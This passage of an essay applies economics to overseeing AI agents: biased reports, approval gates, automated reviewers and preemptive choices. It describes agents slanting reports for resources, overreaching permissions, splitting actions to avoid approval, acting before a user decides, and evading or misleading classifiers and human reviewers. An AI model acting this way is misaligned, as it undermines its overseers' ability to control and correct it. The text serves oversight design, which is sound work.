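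Suppose that an operations department rents the servers and a support department schedules the shifts. In a quiet month, honesty costs the agent 0.20 with operations and gains it 0.04 with support. In private, support hears the truth and operations learns nothing. In public, honesty costs the agent 0.16 overall, so both learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the agent cared more than half as much about shifts as about servers, the gain with support would outweigh the loss with operations, and a public report would be honest. They distinguish five cases:

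| Case | In private | In public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Honest with both | Honest | An adviser who wants what both audiences want |
| One-sided discipline | Honest with one | Honest | A firm that tells investors and a rival about its prospects, and cares more about the investors |
| Mutual discipline | Honest with neither | Honest | A firm that wants a good bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from the other |
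| Subversion | Honest with one | Not honest | A referee who knows that the candidate will read the letter |
| No communication | Honest with neither | Not honest | An adviser with a strong reason to mislead both |

An adviser that is honest with both audiences in private is also honest in public in this model, but the reverse doesn't hold. The first claim depends partly on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of adviser and found cases in which the adviser can convey information in private but nothing it says in public is believable.

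If the booking company's operations and support departments hear from the agent separately, operations learns nothing and rents 50 servers, while support gets the shifts exactly right. The total loss is 0.25, the same as under the binding rule, without anyone having to promise to keep the servers at 50. However, the company has to keep the two reports separate. Once support hears "quiet", operations would like to know, and if the agent expects the departments to talk, the loss goes back to 0.50.

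Koessler and Martimort extend the comparison to decisions on a scale, with a state that can be anything from 0 to 1. When the agent reports privately, each department gets coarse advice, only as precise as its own bias (its disagreement with the agent) allows. If the report is public, both get advice as precise as the average of the two biases allows. A department therefore gains from a public report if its bias is larger than the average and loses if its bias is smaller.

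If the agent would rent 10 servers too many and hire 30 people too many, its average bias is 20. With private reports, operations loses 0.031 and support, which learns nothing, loses 0.083. With a public report, each loses 0.061. Support gains less than operations loses, so the total loss rises from 0.114 to 0.122. But if the agent would rent 20 servers too few and hire 30 people too many, its average bias is only 5. A public report then divides the possible demand into three intervals, and each department loses only 0.016, compared with 0.061 for operations and 0.083 for support in private. If the two biases were equal and opposite, the agent could announce the exact demand in public, even if it couldn't say anything believable to either department alone.

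Public reports also make it harder for departments to set stable rules. With private reports, each department can keep its own cap, whereas a public report gives each a reason to adjust its rule at the other's expense. Suppose the agent agrees with operations about servers but wants support to hire 20 people too many. If operations rents the number the agent reports and support hires that number plus 20, the agent has no reason to lie. But support would do better to drop the extra 20. The agent would then raise its public figure by 10, so support would hire 10 people too many instead of 20, and operations, which relies on the same figure, would rent 10 servers too many. Koessler and Martimort prove that for any pair of smoothly varying rules, at least one department has a reason to change its rule.

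The agent may prefer that nobody learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Both will stay while they think they have a fair chance, but the loser will leave if she learns the truth, so the boss prefers to say nothing, even if an honest public statement would be believable. An agent that reports to two departments might be vague for a similar reason if both overprepare when they are uncertain.

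Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, using a laboratory game with one adviser and several receivers. Participants passed on more information in the games where the theory allows honesty, and adding an audience changed what the adviser told a receiver. These results support the basic mechanism among people but don't show that AI agents respond the same way.

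### The maintenance agent's two readers

In the booking company, engineering sets the hours for refactoring, and purchasing chooses the cloud supplier. The maintenance agent still has a reason to blame the code for the slow booking page, because that gets it more hours. Suppose it would also mildly prefer a good supplier. If it posts one report in a shared channel, purchasing may read that the code is at fault and renew the contract with a supplier whose disks are slow.

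The company could ask for two separate reports. The agent would then have no reason to mislead purchasing, as long as it believed that engineering would never see purchasing's report. This is difficult to arrange because an AI agent's reports usually end up in logs that several people can read, and the two departments have good reasons to compare their reports.

It is safer for engineering to set the quarter's refactoring hours before anybody asks the agent about the page. The agent's answer then can't change the hours, so the company can share the report freely. Letting the agent spend a fixed refactoring budget as it likes has the same effect, as long as the size of the budget doesn't depend on the report. Both arrangements fail if the agent expects a bad report on the code to lead to a larger budget next quarter.

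If fixed hours aren't enough because the agent is also biased about suppliers, Moroni's result suggests a small concession. Engineering could commit to granting slightly more refactoring time when the agent reports something it would rather not admit, such as that its preferred supplier's disks are slow. The concession should start very small, because too large a one gives the agent a reason to blame the disks when the code is at fault.

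None of this helps if the agent has a slant toward blaming the code no matter who reads the report. The company can test for this by giving fresh copies of the agent the same measurements, telling some that the report will determine the refactoring hours and others that the hours are already set. If the copies blame the code more often when the hours depend on the report, setting the hours in advance should improve the advice. If they blame it equally often in both cases, and more often than the measurements justify, the company should look for a different adviser or correct for the slant.

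## Putting an approval gate on what the agent proposes

An adviser leaves the principal to choose the action. Many AI agents go further and draft a specific action, such as a refund or a database change, which takes effect only if the principal approves it. She can reject the action, but she doesn't choose it herself. The safety of this compromise between delegating and deciding depends heavily on what happens if she says no.

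### What happens after a no

The basic model of a veto comes from local politics. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who put a spending proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to the level set by law. The officials know what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible.

Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 1 and the default is 0. The default is 1 below her ideal, so she accepts any proposal up to 2, which is equally far above it. The officials propose 2, and she is no better off than under the default. If the default is 0.8, rejecting a proposal leaves her only 0.2 short, so nothing above 1.2 passes. In general, the highest proposal that passes is twice her ideal minus the default. If the default is at or above her ideal, no increase passes.

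Against an extreme agent, the veto alone therefore leaves her no better off than the default. All the improvement comes from a better default, which here cuts the outcome's distance from her ideal from 1 to 0.2. The veto hardly matters against a moderate agent. Officials who wanted to spend 1.1 would propose 1.1 under either default, and she would accept.

Romer and Rosenthal reach what they call a "seemingly perverse and paradoxical" conclusion, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking anybody, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no services at all. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal tested the theory on school budgets in Oregon. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, such a district kept at least the previous year's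 spending. This safety net made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets.

If no one approves an AI agent's proposal, usually nothing happens, which can be a bad outcome. Suppose the booking company's website is down and the agent proposes to rewrite much of the code behind it. If rejecting the proposal leaves the site down, the engineer on duty will approve almost any rewrite that brings it back. She will approve only a rewrite that improves on yesterday's working version if rejecting the proposal restores that version.

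The default can also move. If the agent may make a new proposal after each decision, every change that passes becomes the default for the next one. This does no harm to a reviewer who has to approve every step, since each step must leave her at least as well off as the last. A group is less safe. Suppose sales, support and finance each have 30 hours of the agent's time, and any two of them can approve a change. The agent would rather spend the hours on refactoring, and makes three proposals in turn:

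| Proposal | Sales | Support | Finance | Refactoring | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | Sales, support |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 | Sales, finance |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 75 | Support, finance |

Every department ends up with far less than it had, even though a majority gained at each step. These departments look only one vote ahead, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a proposer who controls the agenda gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even if voters anticipate later votes. The result requires a condition on voters' preferences that holds when they are dividing up a resource. A company that lets any two of several reviewers approve a change should therefore name one person who has to approve every step.

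### Choosing the default when the agent knows more

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who know exactly what each proposal means for them, a person who reviews an AI agent's work usually knows less than the agent. *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008) showed that a less-informed principal can still get the best outcome available to her by choosing the right default in advance.

Mylovanov's (2004) working paper of the same title works this out for the benchmark model, in which the agent would rent ten servers too many. The principal sets the default at 90 servers. If the agent proposes 60, she can infer that the right number is 50, but she can only choose between 60 and 90, so she approves 60. The same reasoning leads her to approve every proposal below 90. If the agent asks for more than 90, she vetoes it and gets 90.

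The outcome is the same as under the best cap, and so is the loss, 0.0087. The cap worked only if she could promise not to interfere with the agent's choice. Here she keeps the right to interfere and only has to commit to what happens when she does.

A moderate default, such as 50 servers, would work less well. If she thought the agent was asking for what it really wanted, she would veto any proposal between 50 and 70. For example, she would infer from a proposal of 60 that the right number is 50, so she would veto it and get 50. The agent therefore avoids most of these numbers. In one of the better equilibria, it proposes 70 whenever the right number is between 50 and 70, and 90 whenever it is between 70 and 80. Her loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.010 if the agent decides alone. Mylovanov shows that the best default becomes more extreme as the agent's bias shrinks. It is 70 for a bias of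 30 servers and 90 for a bias of ten.

The best default also depends on the kind of bias. Suppose an agent hedges towards the middle, so it rents 25 servers when the company needs none and 75 when it needs 100. Mylovanov notes that the principal does best to let this agent decide, and a default of 50 has the same effect. Every proposal is then half as far from the right number as the default, so the principal approves them all.

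These results depend on her having only one alternative to the proposal. Mylovanov shows that if she can replace a proposal with several other actions, she overrules the agent too often, the agent adjusts, and both end up worse off. Many tools for reviewing an AI agent's work let a person edit a proposal or send it back with instructions. Such a gate is really a way of taking advice, and an agent that anticipates the edits has the same reason to exaggerate as an adviser. (If the agent has a fixed slant and doesn't respond to how people use its proposals, she can safely edit them.)

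The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. Mylovanov describes two British procedures for rules that ministers make under powers from Parliament. One requires Parliament's explicit approval, while under the other a rule becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. If an agent's proposal gets no answer, it should probably count as rejected when the action is hard to undo. A reversible action can go ahead, since the reviewer can still correct it.

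A gate can cover only some of the decisions of one kind. In another of Mylovanov's examples, the US Congress provided $340 million for a system that tracks foreign visitors, but its committees had to approve a spending plan before the department could use $160 million of it. The other $180 million was available whether or not the committees approved the plan, so the department couldn't threaten Congress with having no system at all.

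### Veto or free rein

Dessein's finding that a veto typically makes the principal worse off applies when she can't choose the default. In the benchmark, as Mylovanov restates it, free delegation beats a veto if the agent's bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to the top of the scale. That limit is 33 servers with a default of 0 and 10 servers with a default of 70. Above it, the veto is better as long as the principal isn't too averse to risk.

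In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino (2007) also found that a veto beats delegation if it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. Suppose an agent could make ten changes. Seven would earn the company $200 each, and three would lose it $500 each. If the agent makes all ten, the company loses $100. If the prospect of a veto makes it drop the three bad ones, the company gains $1,400, even if the reviewer never rejects anything.

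A gate with a very high approval rate may be working well, or it may be doing nothing because the reviewer approves whatever she sees. The approval rate alone doesn't show which.

Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent that wants the same thing whatever the facts, such as one that wants every change merged regardless of quality. They find that a veto rule is best if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo. This suits a company that would rather keep its old software another month than release a faulty version.

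### When the agent doesn't know what will pass

Reviewers sometimes ask an agent for several options instead of one proposal. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) studied when a proposer would offer a choice without being told to. In their model, the proposer needs the other side's approval and isn't sure what the other side wants.

Suppose the agent wants 100 hours for refactoring and the default is none. The reviewer wants either 30 or 80 hours, and the agent doesn't know which. If she wants 30, she accepts up to 60, and if she wants 80, she accepts up to 160. A proposal of 100 risks a veto, while a proposal of 60 is certain to pass but may give up 40 hours she would have approved. The agent can do better by offering a choice of 60 or 99 hours. A reviewer who wants 30 takes 60. One who wants 80 would be equally happy with 60 and 100, so she prefers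 99 to 60.

In this example, offering a menu helps only the agent. In the general model, a menu can leave both sides better off than a single proposal, and Kartik and colleagues note that the reviewer sometimes gets exactly what she wants. They also find that the proposer offers less choice when the two sides' preferences are more likely to agree. This reverses the usual pattern in delegation, where people who agree with the principal get more freedom. Here the agent offers a choice only to avoid a veto, so it has little reason to offer one when it expects approval.

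A reviewer should tell the agent what she wants but not the most she would tolerate, because an agent that knows her limit can propose exactly that.

| Model | Who can veto | Who lacks information | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Rosenthal | Voters | Nobody | Set by law |
| Dessein | Principal | Principal, about the facts | Fixed |
| Marino | Principal | Principal, about the facts | Fixed |
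| Mylovanov | Principal | Principal, about the facts | She chooses it in advance |
| Kartik and colleagues | The side that receives the proposal | Proposer, about what will pass | Status quo |

Most of this work is about a single decision. Kleiner analyzes several decisions and includes the case where the agent can refuse the principal's offer, which makes the analysis a model of veto bargaining as well.

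### Packages

Suppose the booking company's agent proposes a release with a security update worth 3 to the company and a search page rewrite worth −2. The release is worth 1 overall, so a reviewer who can only approve or reject all of it approves it. If she could decide on each part, she would approve the update and reject the rewrite, and the company would gain 3. The agent could have paired the update with any change that harmed the company by up to 3 and still expected approval.

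When the agent's proposed changes are independent, approving them separately lets the reviewer accept only the good ones. If she approves them as a package, the result is worse by the total harm from the changes she would have rejected.

A bad default makes this worse. The update is worth 3 only because the site stays exposed to attack if she rejects the proposal. If the company installed security updates automatically, the agent would have to propose the rewrite alone, and she would reject it.

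An agent can create a harmful package without trying to get anything past the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account. The role included the access the person wanted, so a reviewer checking only whether the request had been met could easily have approved it.

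Other changes depend on each other, so the agent should propose them as a single item. Suppose a library update alone would be worth −4 to the company, because the website would stop working. The matching code change alone would be worth −1, and the two together would be worth 3. A reviewer who judges each one separately rejects both, and one who approves only the update breaks the site. A proposal should therefore be the smallest set of changes that leaves the system working, whatever the reviewer decides about the other proposals.

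### Approving without deciding

A reviewer who can't judge a proposal gains little from the right to reject it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can keep formal authority over a decision while another has the real authority. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent each try to find out how good several projects are. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, it recommends its favourite and she approves.

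Suppose the approver's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. She learns the facts in 10% of cases and the agent learns them in 90%. The agent then effectively decides in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), although she signs off on every one. Her average gain is 10 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.8. It is sensible for her to approve proposals she doesn't understand, because some projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which, so picking one herself would be risky. Rejecting everything she doesn't understand would cut her average gain to 10.

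If she put in more effort to learn the facts, the agent might put in less, because its gain from finding a good project falls as she becomes more likely to overrule it. If she learned the facts in half the cases and the agent's success rate fell to 60% as a result, her average gain would be 50 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 80 = 74, slightly less than before, even without counting her extra work. An AI agent may not react this way, depending on its training.

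Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to the agent, including urgent decisions and a principal with too much to oversee. Sharing the job among several principals can have the same effect, because each gains less from investigating. A company that adds a second approver may therefore find that each relies on the other to investigate. Software already has the problem of too much to oversee. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

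The agent also gains authority by choosing the options. If it presents three cloud suppliers and leaves out a cheaper fourth, the reviewer can compare the three carefully and still miss the best one. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers formally sign off. Park tested language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, changing the circumstances to see whether the recommendations changed. An open model became much less able to change its recommendation after its developer trained it to be safe and helpful, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Giving such a model more context may not change its proposal, even when the context matters.

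The explanation that comes with a proposal can also mislead. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) model an AI whose developer rewards it for how helpful its answers seem during the conversation, not for the outcome. The user can always veto an action. Such an AI may dwell on an option's surprising features because they make its answer more convincing. In one example, a rational user gains nothing from the AI even though everything it says is true.

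A reviewer can protect herself by writing down what matters to her before she reads the proposal, and by asking the agent which options it rejected and why. She can also ask for evidence she can check, such as a test she can run herself. Aghion and Tirole call this hard information, as opposed to soft information, which she has to take on trust, such as the agent's statement that the change is safe.

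### How people use the gate

The best recent data on human approval comes from coding agents, which ask for permission before running commands or changing files outside a protected area. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

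Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often, and the user is well placed to judge whether a plan is what she wants. A rejected plan is also easy to replace, because the agent can write another. But these rejections don't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, since many may reflect a change of mind.

Many users let the agent skip some approval requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar choice in its coding agent, where users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users who pick the second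 option delegate a category of decisions, although it feels like answering one question.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger at the gate. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

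Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Attention fell with repetition, with testers blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the catch rate is so low that even owners who caught three times as many dangerous commands would miss more than half. It also changes the refund example, which assumed that a reviewer would catch three-quarters of wrong payments, making a $4 review worthwhile for payments above $267. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $1,470.

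### Letting another model review

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started using automated reviewers. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing files within the project need no review. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks most other actions before they run. Its quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the blocked actions reduces that to 0.4%. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide.

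The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. When its engineers included both the explanations and the output from the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on their test of overreaching actions. This suggests that human reviewers should also look at what an agent proposes before reading its reasons, although Anthropic tested only the classifier.

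OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions that would leave the sandbox, the protected area where its coding agent works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the coding agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

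The table shows how often reviewers let dangerous actions through in several tests.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Paid testers | 86% |
| The same commands | Claude Code's auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real cases of a coding agent overreaching | Claude Code's auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Claude Code's auto mode | 5.7% |
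| Artificial cases of overreaching | OpenAI's reviewer | 9.7% |
| Artificial cases of hidden hostile instructions | OpenAI's reviewer | 0.7% |
| 128 ambiguous requests | Claude Code's auto mode | 81% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The last figure comes from an outside stress test covered in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It is high partly because many risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks.

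In most of the missed cases that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Automated reviewers are therefore much better than tired people at detecting a dangerous command, but they are weaker at judging what the user wanted, which the user knows without effort.

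Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and another model graded the sessions, so some of the gap may not be due to the mode.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers found ways to mislead it. It also does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, which could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

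### How finely to divide a proposal

More questions give a person more control over each part of a proposal, but they also use up her attention. Suppose there is a chance q that one part of a proposal is bad, and that approving it would cost L. If she notices a bad part with probability d, and looking at the part separately costs c, a separate question is worth asking when

d·q·L > c.

A change to stored customer data might have a 5% chance of being wrong and cost $2,000 if it is. If c is $4 and she notices 17% of bad changes, asking her about it is worth $17 on average. After 50 other questions, when she notices only 5%, asking is worth $5, barely more than it costs. A change to the wording of a code comment might have a 1% chance of being wrong and cost $50 to fix, so a separate question about it is worth at most $0.50. Asking it would also make her less likely to notice a bad data change.

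The company should remove approval requests that are almost always granted before it adds new ones. An automated check can handle individual commands, because you can usually tell from the command itself whether it is dangerous. The person should make the decisions that depend on what she wants or knows.

An agent can also divide its proposals too finely. If refunds above $267 need approval, an agent can pay a customer $500 in two parts of $250 without asking. The company should apply the limit to each customer's total refunds over a period. Ten small changes to the search page may each look harmless but together amount to a redesign that nobody would have approved. The reviewer needs to see the combined effect of the changes as well as the list.

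At the start of each month, the booking company's engineer could approve a plan that lists which parts of the code the maintenance agent will rewrite and which migrations it will run. An automated reviewer could check the commands that carry out the plan. The engineer would then review each release, separately approving or rejecting each set of changes that works without the others. If she rejects a set, the release goes ahead without it, and security updates are included whatever she decides. Each migration would need her explicit approval after the agent has tried it on a copy of the data, and if she doesn't answer, the database stays as it is.

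## Keeping delegated choices from settling the decisions that are kept

An approval gate protects only the decisions that reach it. The booking company's engineer could review every release carefully and still find, when the cloud contract comes up for renewal, that the maintenance agent's small choices over the past year have left only one supplier she can afford. This is preemption, in which a delegated choice narrows or settles a decision the principal meant to keep.

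### How a small choice settles a large one

Most often, the early choice makes the alternatives more expensive. Suppose switching to a rival supplier would save the company $30,000 over the next contract, but the agent has made forty changes that rely on services only the current supplier offers. Each change would cost $1,250 to rewrite, or $50,000 in total, so the company stays and forgoes the $30,000. With only ten such changes, the company would have switched and paid $12,500 for the rewriting. In either case, the company loses the smaller of the switching cost and the saving. Someone who reviews the changes one by one sees at most $1,250 at stake in each.

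A delegated choice can also use up something the retained decision needs. If a migration on the third of the month takes 110 minutes of the two hours of downtime, only ten minutes are left for a release the engineer planned for the twentieth.

The agent can also settle a kept decision by making a promise. If it tells customers that their old booking links will work until December, the company has to keep the old system running until then or break the promise.

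Finally, the agent's choices can determine the facts that the principal later relies on. Suppose the agent tunes the booking page to the current supplier's disks and then measures the page's speed with that supplier and with a rival. Both measurements are accurate, but the rival does badly because the agent tuned the page for the current supplier.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't want the outcome. An agent that picks the current supplier's library out of habit makes it just as hard to switch suppliers as an agent that picks it hoping the company will stay.

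### A worked example

Let a₁ be how far the code leans towards the current supplier's own services, which the agent decides, and a₂ how far the next contract leans towards that supplier, which the principal decides. Both count points away from what would suit the company if the other decision didn't matter, so zero is ideal for each. A mismatch also costs money, because the company pays for services its code doesn't use, or uses services that its contract prices badly. The principal's loss is

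a₁² + a₂² + (a₁ − a₂)².

The agent's loss is the same except that it wants the contract to lean b points further:

a₁² + (a₂ − b)² + (a₁ − a₂)².

If the agent chooses first, the principal sees a₁ and cannot change it, so she minimises a₂² + (a₁ − a₂)² by choosing a₂ = a₁/2. An agent that expects this replaces a₂ with a₁/2 in its own loss and gets a₁² + (a₁/2 − b)² + a₁²/4, which is smallest at a₁ = b/3. The principal then chooses a₂ = b/6, and her loss is b²/9 + b²/36 + b²/36 = b²/6.

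If b is 60, the code leans 20 points, the contract leans 10, and the principal loses 600. The agent loses 3,000, compared with 3,600 if neither the code nor the contract leaned.

An auditor who looked only at the contract would agree that leaning 10 points is the principal's best choice, given code that leans 20. The company wouldn't find the problem by testing the agent on libraries either, because the two sides agree about a₁ taken alone, and the agent chooses zero for the code if the contract is already at zero.

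If the principal decides a₂ first, the agent's best reply is a₁ = a₂/2. She therefore chooses a₂ = 0, the agent chooses a₁ = 0, and her loss is zero. The agent has the same bias as before, so the improvement comes from the order of the decisions. She would do equally well by choosing the contract without looking at the code, provided the agent knew that she wouldn't look.

Deciding afterwards to ignore the code works less well. With the code at 20, her loss from a contract at zero is 800 instead of 600. An agent that believed in advance that she would accept the extra 200 would have no reason to lean. But an agent that leans out of habit would do it anyway, and she would take the extra loss without having prevented the leaning.

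Keeping the second decision still helps her, even when the decisions are made in the wrong order. An agent that controlled both would choose 20 for the code and 40 for the contract, which would cost her 2,400.

When the agent goes first, the principal loses more if the link is stronger. If the mismatch term has weight k, the loss is k²b²/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)). This is less than 1% of b² at k = 0.1, 17% at k = 1 and 43% at k = 10, and it approaches half of b² as k grows.

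### What the principal loses by going first

In the example, the agent knows nothing useful, so the principal loses nothing by going first. Now suppose that the code should lean θ points towards the supplier for technical reasons that only the agent can see, where θ has mean zero and variance σ². The first term in both losses becomes (a₁ − θ)².

If the principal fixes the contract first, she still picks zero. The agent compromises at θ/2, and her expected loss is σ²/2. If the agent goes first, it chooses (2θ + b)/3, and she sets the contract at half that value. Her expected loss is then σ²/3 + b²/6, because the contract now reflects both the technical needs and the agent's bias.

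She does better by going first, settling the retained decision early, when the agent's bias about that decision (b) is larger than the typical size of what only the agent knows about the delegated one (σ). If b is 60 and technical needs typically move the answer by 30 points, her loss is 450 if she goes first and 900 if she goes second. If those needs typically move it by 90 points, her loss is 4,050 if she goes first and 3,300 if she goes second.

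### Models of coordinated decisions

Economists have mostly studied linked decisions of this kind in firms whose divisions need to coordinate. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a firm with two divisions. Each division has a decision that should fit local conditions, which only its manager knows, and each division loses δ times the squared gap between the two decisions. The managers care more about their own division than about the other. Headquarters can either make both decisions after hearing from the managers or let the managers talk to each other and decide separately.

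Headquarters should take over only when the managers' bias and the need for coordination are both large. As the need for coordination (δ) grows, the managers become less honest with headquarters, because they expect it to impose a compromise, and more honest with each other, because each needs to know what the other will do. Alonso and colleagues found that if the managers give their own division less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight, separate decisions are better however much coordination matters. Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, also found that the performance gap between central and separate decisions doesn't consistently grow or shrink as coordination becomes more important.

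These results assume that the managers decide at the same time. When one decides first and the other sees the choice and follows, the leader suits himself more, because he knows that the follower will have to adjust. Suppose division 1's conditions call for 100 and division 2's for 0, both managers know this, and each cares only about his own division. They would choose:

| | Headquarters decides both | Managers decide at once | Division 1 decides first |
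|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 60 and 40 | 67 and 33 | 80 and 40 |
| δ = 10 | 51 and 49 | 52 and 48 | 92 and 84 |

When the managers decide simultaneously, a greater need to coordinate brings their decisions close to headquarters' compromise, but when division 1 decides first, a greater need to coordinate lets it impose its own preferences on both divisions. Alonso and colleagues found that when one division decides first, headquarters does better for any degree of bias once coordination is important enough, although for a given importance of coordination, separate decisions still do better if the bias is small enough.

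Going second also makes the follower less honest, because he has more reason to exaggerate his needs to influence the leader. The leader therefore knows less about what will happen next. In the booking company, the purchasing department might overstate how likely it is to change supplier, and the agent would then build protection that nobody needs.

General Motors used pay to address a similar conflict. Before 1918, its division managers earned a share of their own division's profits, and some could gain by acting against the company's interests. A later bonus plan also rewarded them for the profits of the whole corporation. A company can't pay a rented AI model a bonus, but it can tell the agent its supplier plans. This helps if the agent favors one supplier only because it lacks that information.

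*Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies a principal who delegates two decisions but ties them together. Two parties report what they need, and each then chooses from a range that depends on the other's report. Suppose two teams each choose a number between 0 and 100, their needs are evenly spread, and a mismatch does as much harm as a poor fit. Under the best rule of this kind, if the second team reports 50, the first may choose anything from 33 to 67. If the second reports 0, the first may choose anything up to 60. If a mismatch does twice as much harm, the range after a report of 50 narrows to between 40 and 60. Gan and colleagues show that both parties lose discretion as coordination becomes more important, and that a party that becomes more important gains discretion while the other loses it.

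The principal must be able to commit to the ranges, and each party must care only about its own decision. A party that cared about the other's decision would slant its report to move the other's range. The agent in the worked example does care about the contract. But the company can still apply the idea in one direction, without a report from the agent, by letting its own supplier plans determine which libraries the agent may choose.

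### What coding agents choose by default

An AI agent often makes early choices that nobody thinks of as decisions. Ong notes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that an agent asked for a starter app also picks a framework, a database, a login system and a hosting company, and that these choices shape the whole project.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests on four new projects, without naming any product. For JavaScript websites, it always chose to deploy on Vercel, a hosting company. It never made a traditional cloud provider its first choice on any project. In 204 cases (8%), it made no clear pick because it first asked a question or asked for permission.

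Whether the agent had the authority to make these choices depends on the request. Someone who writes "add user authentication" has left the choice of product to the agent, while someone who writes "i need a database, what should i use" has asked for advice. In Ong and Vikati's example, the agent answered the database question with a recommendation, then installed the software and set up the connection without waiting for the user to decide.

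The study covers one agent on small, new projects, and Claude Code itself extracted the picks from the answers. An established company's code would constrain the agent more.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, repeats the requests with Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and shows how one choice can settle another. On projects that used the Next.js framework, the agent always deployed to Vercel. Vercel's hosting can't keep open the connection a program needs to send email directly, so the agent chose Resend, an email service, in 86% of its picks there. On a Python project that could send its own mail, it wrote its own code 60% of the time. A company that lets an agent pick the framework may therefore also be letting it pick the hosting and email suppliers.

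The newer model also wrote its own code instead of choosing a product in 21% of its picks, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About a third of these home-made parts (53 of 163) came with a note naming a product that could replace them, usually behind a small interface, so that a later switch would mean changing little code. All 16 of its home-made caches, which keep recent results ready for reuse, named Redis as the replacement. The agent expected the company to need Redis once it ran the program on several servers, and said so. This is a careful way to make a choice that might bind someone later. (Amplifying sells similar benchmarks to makers of software tools, so it has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter.)

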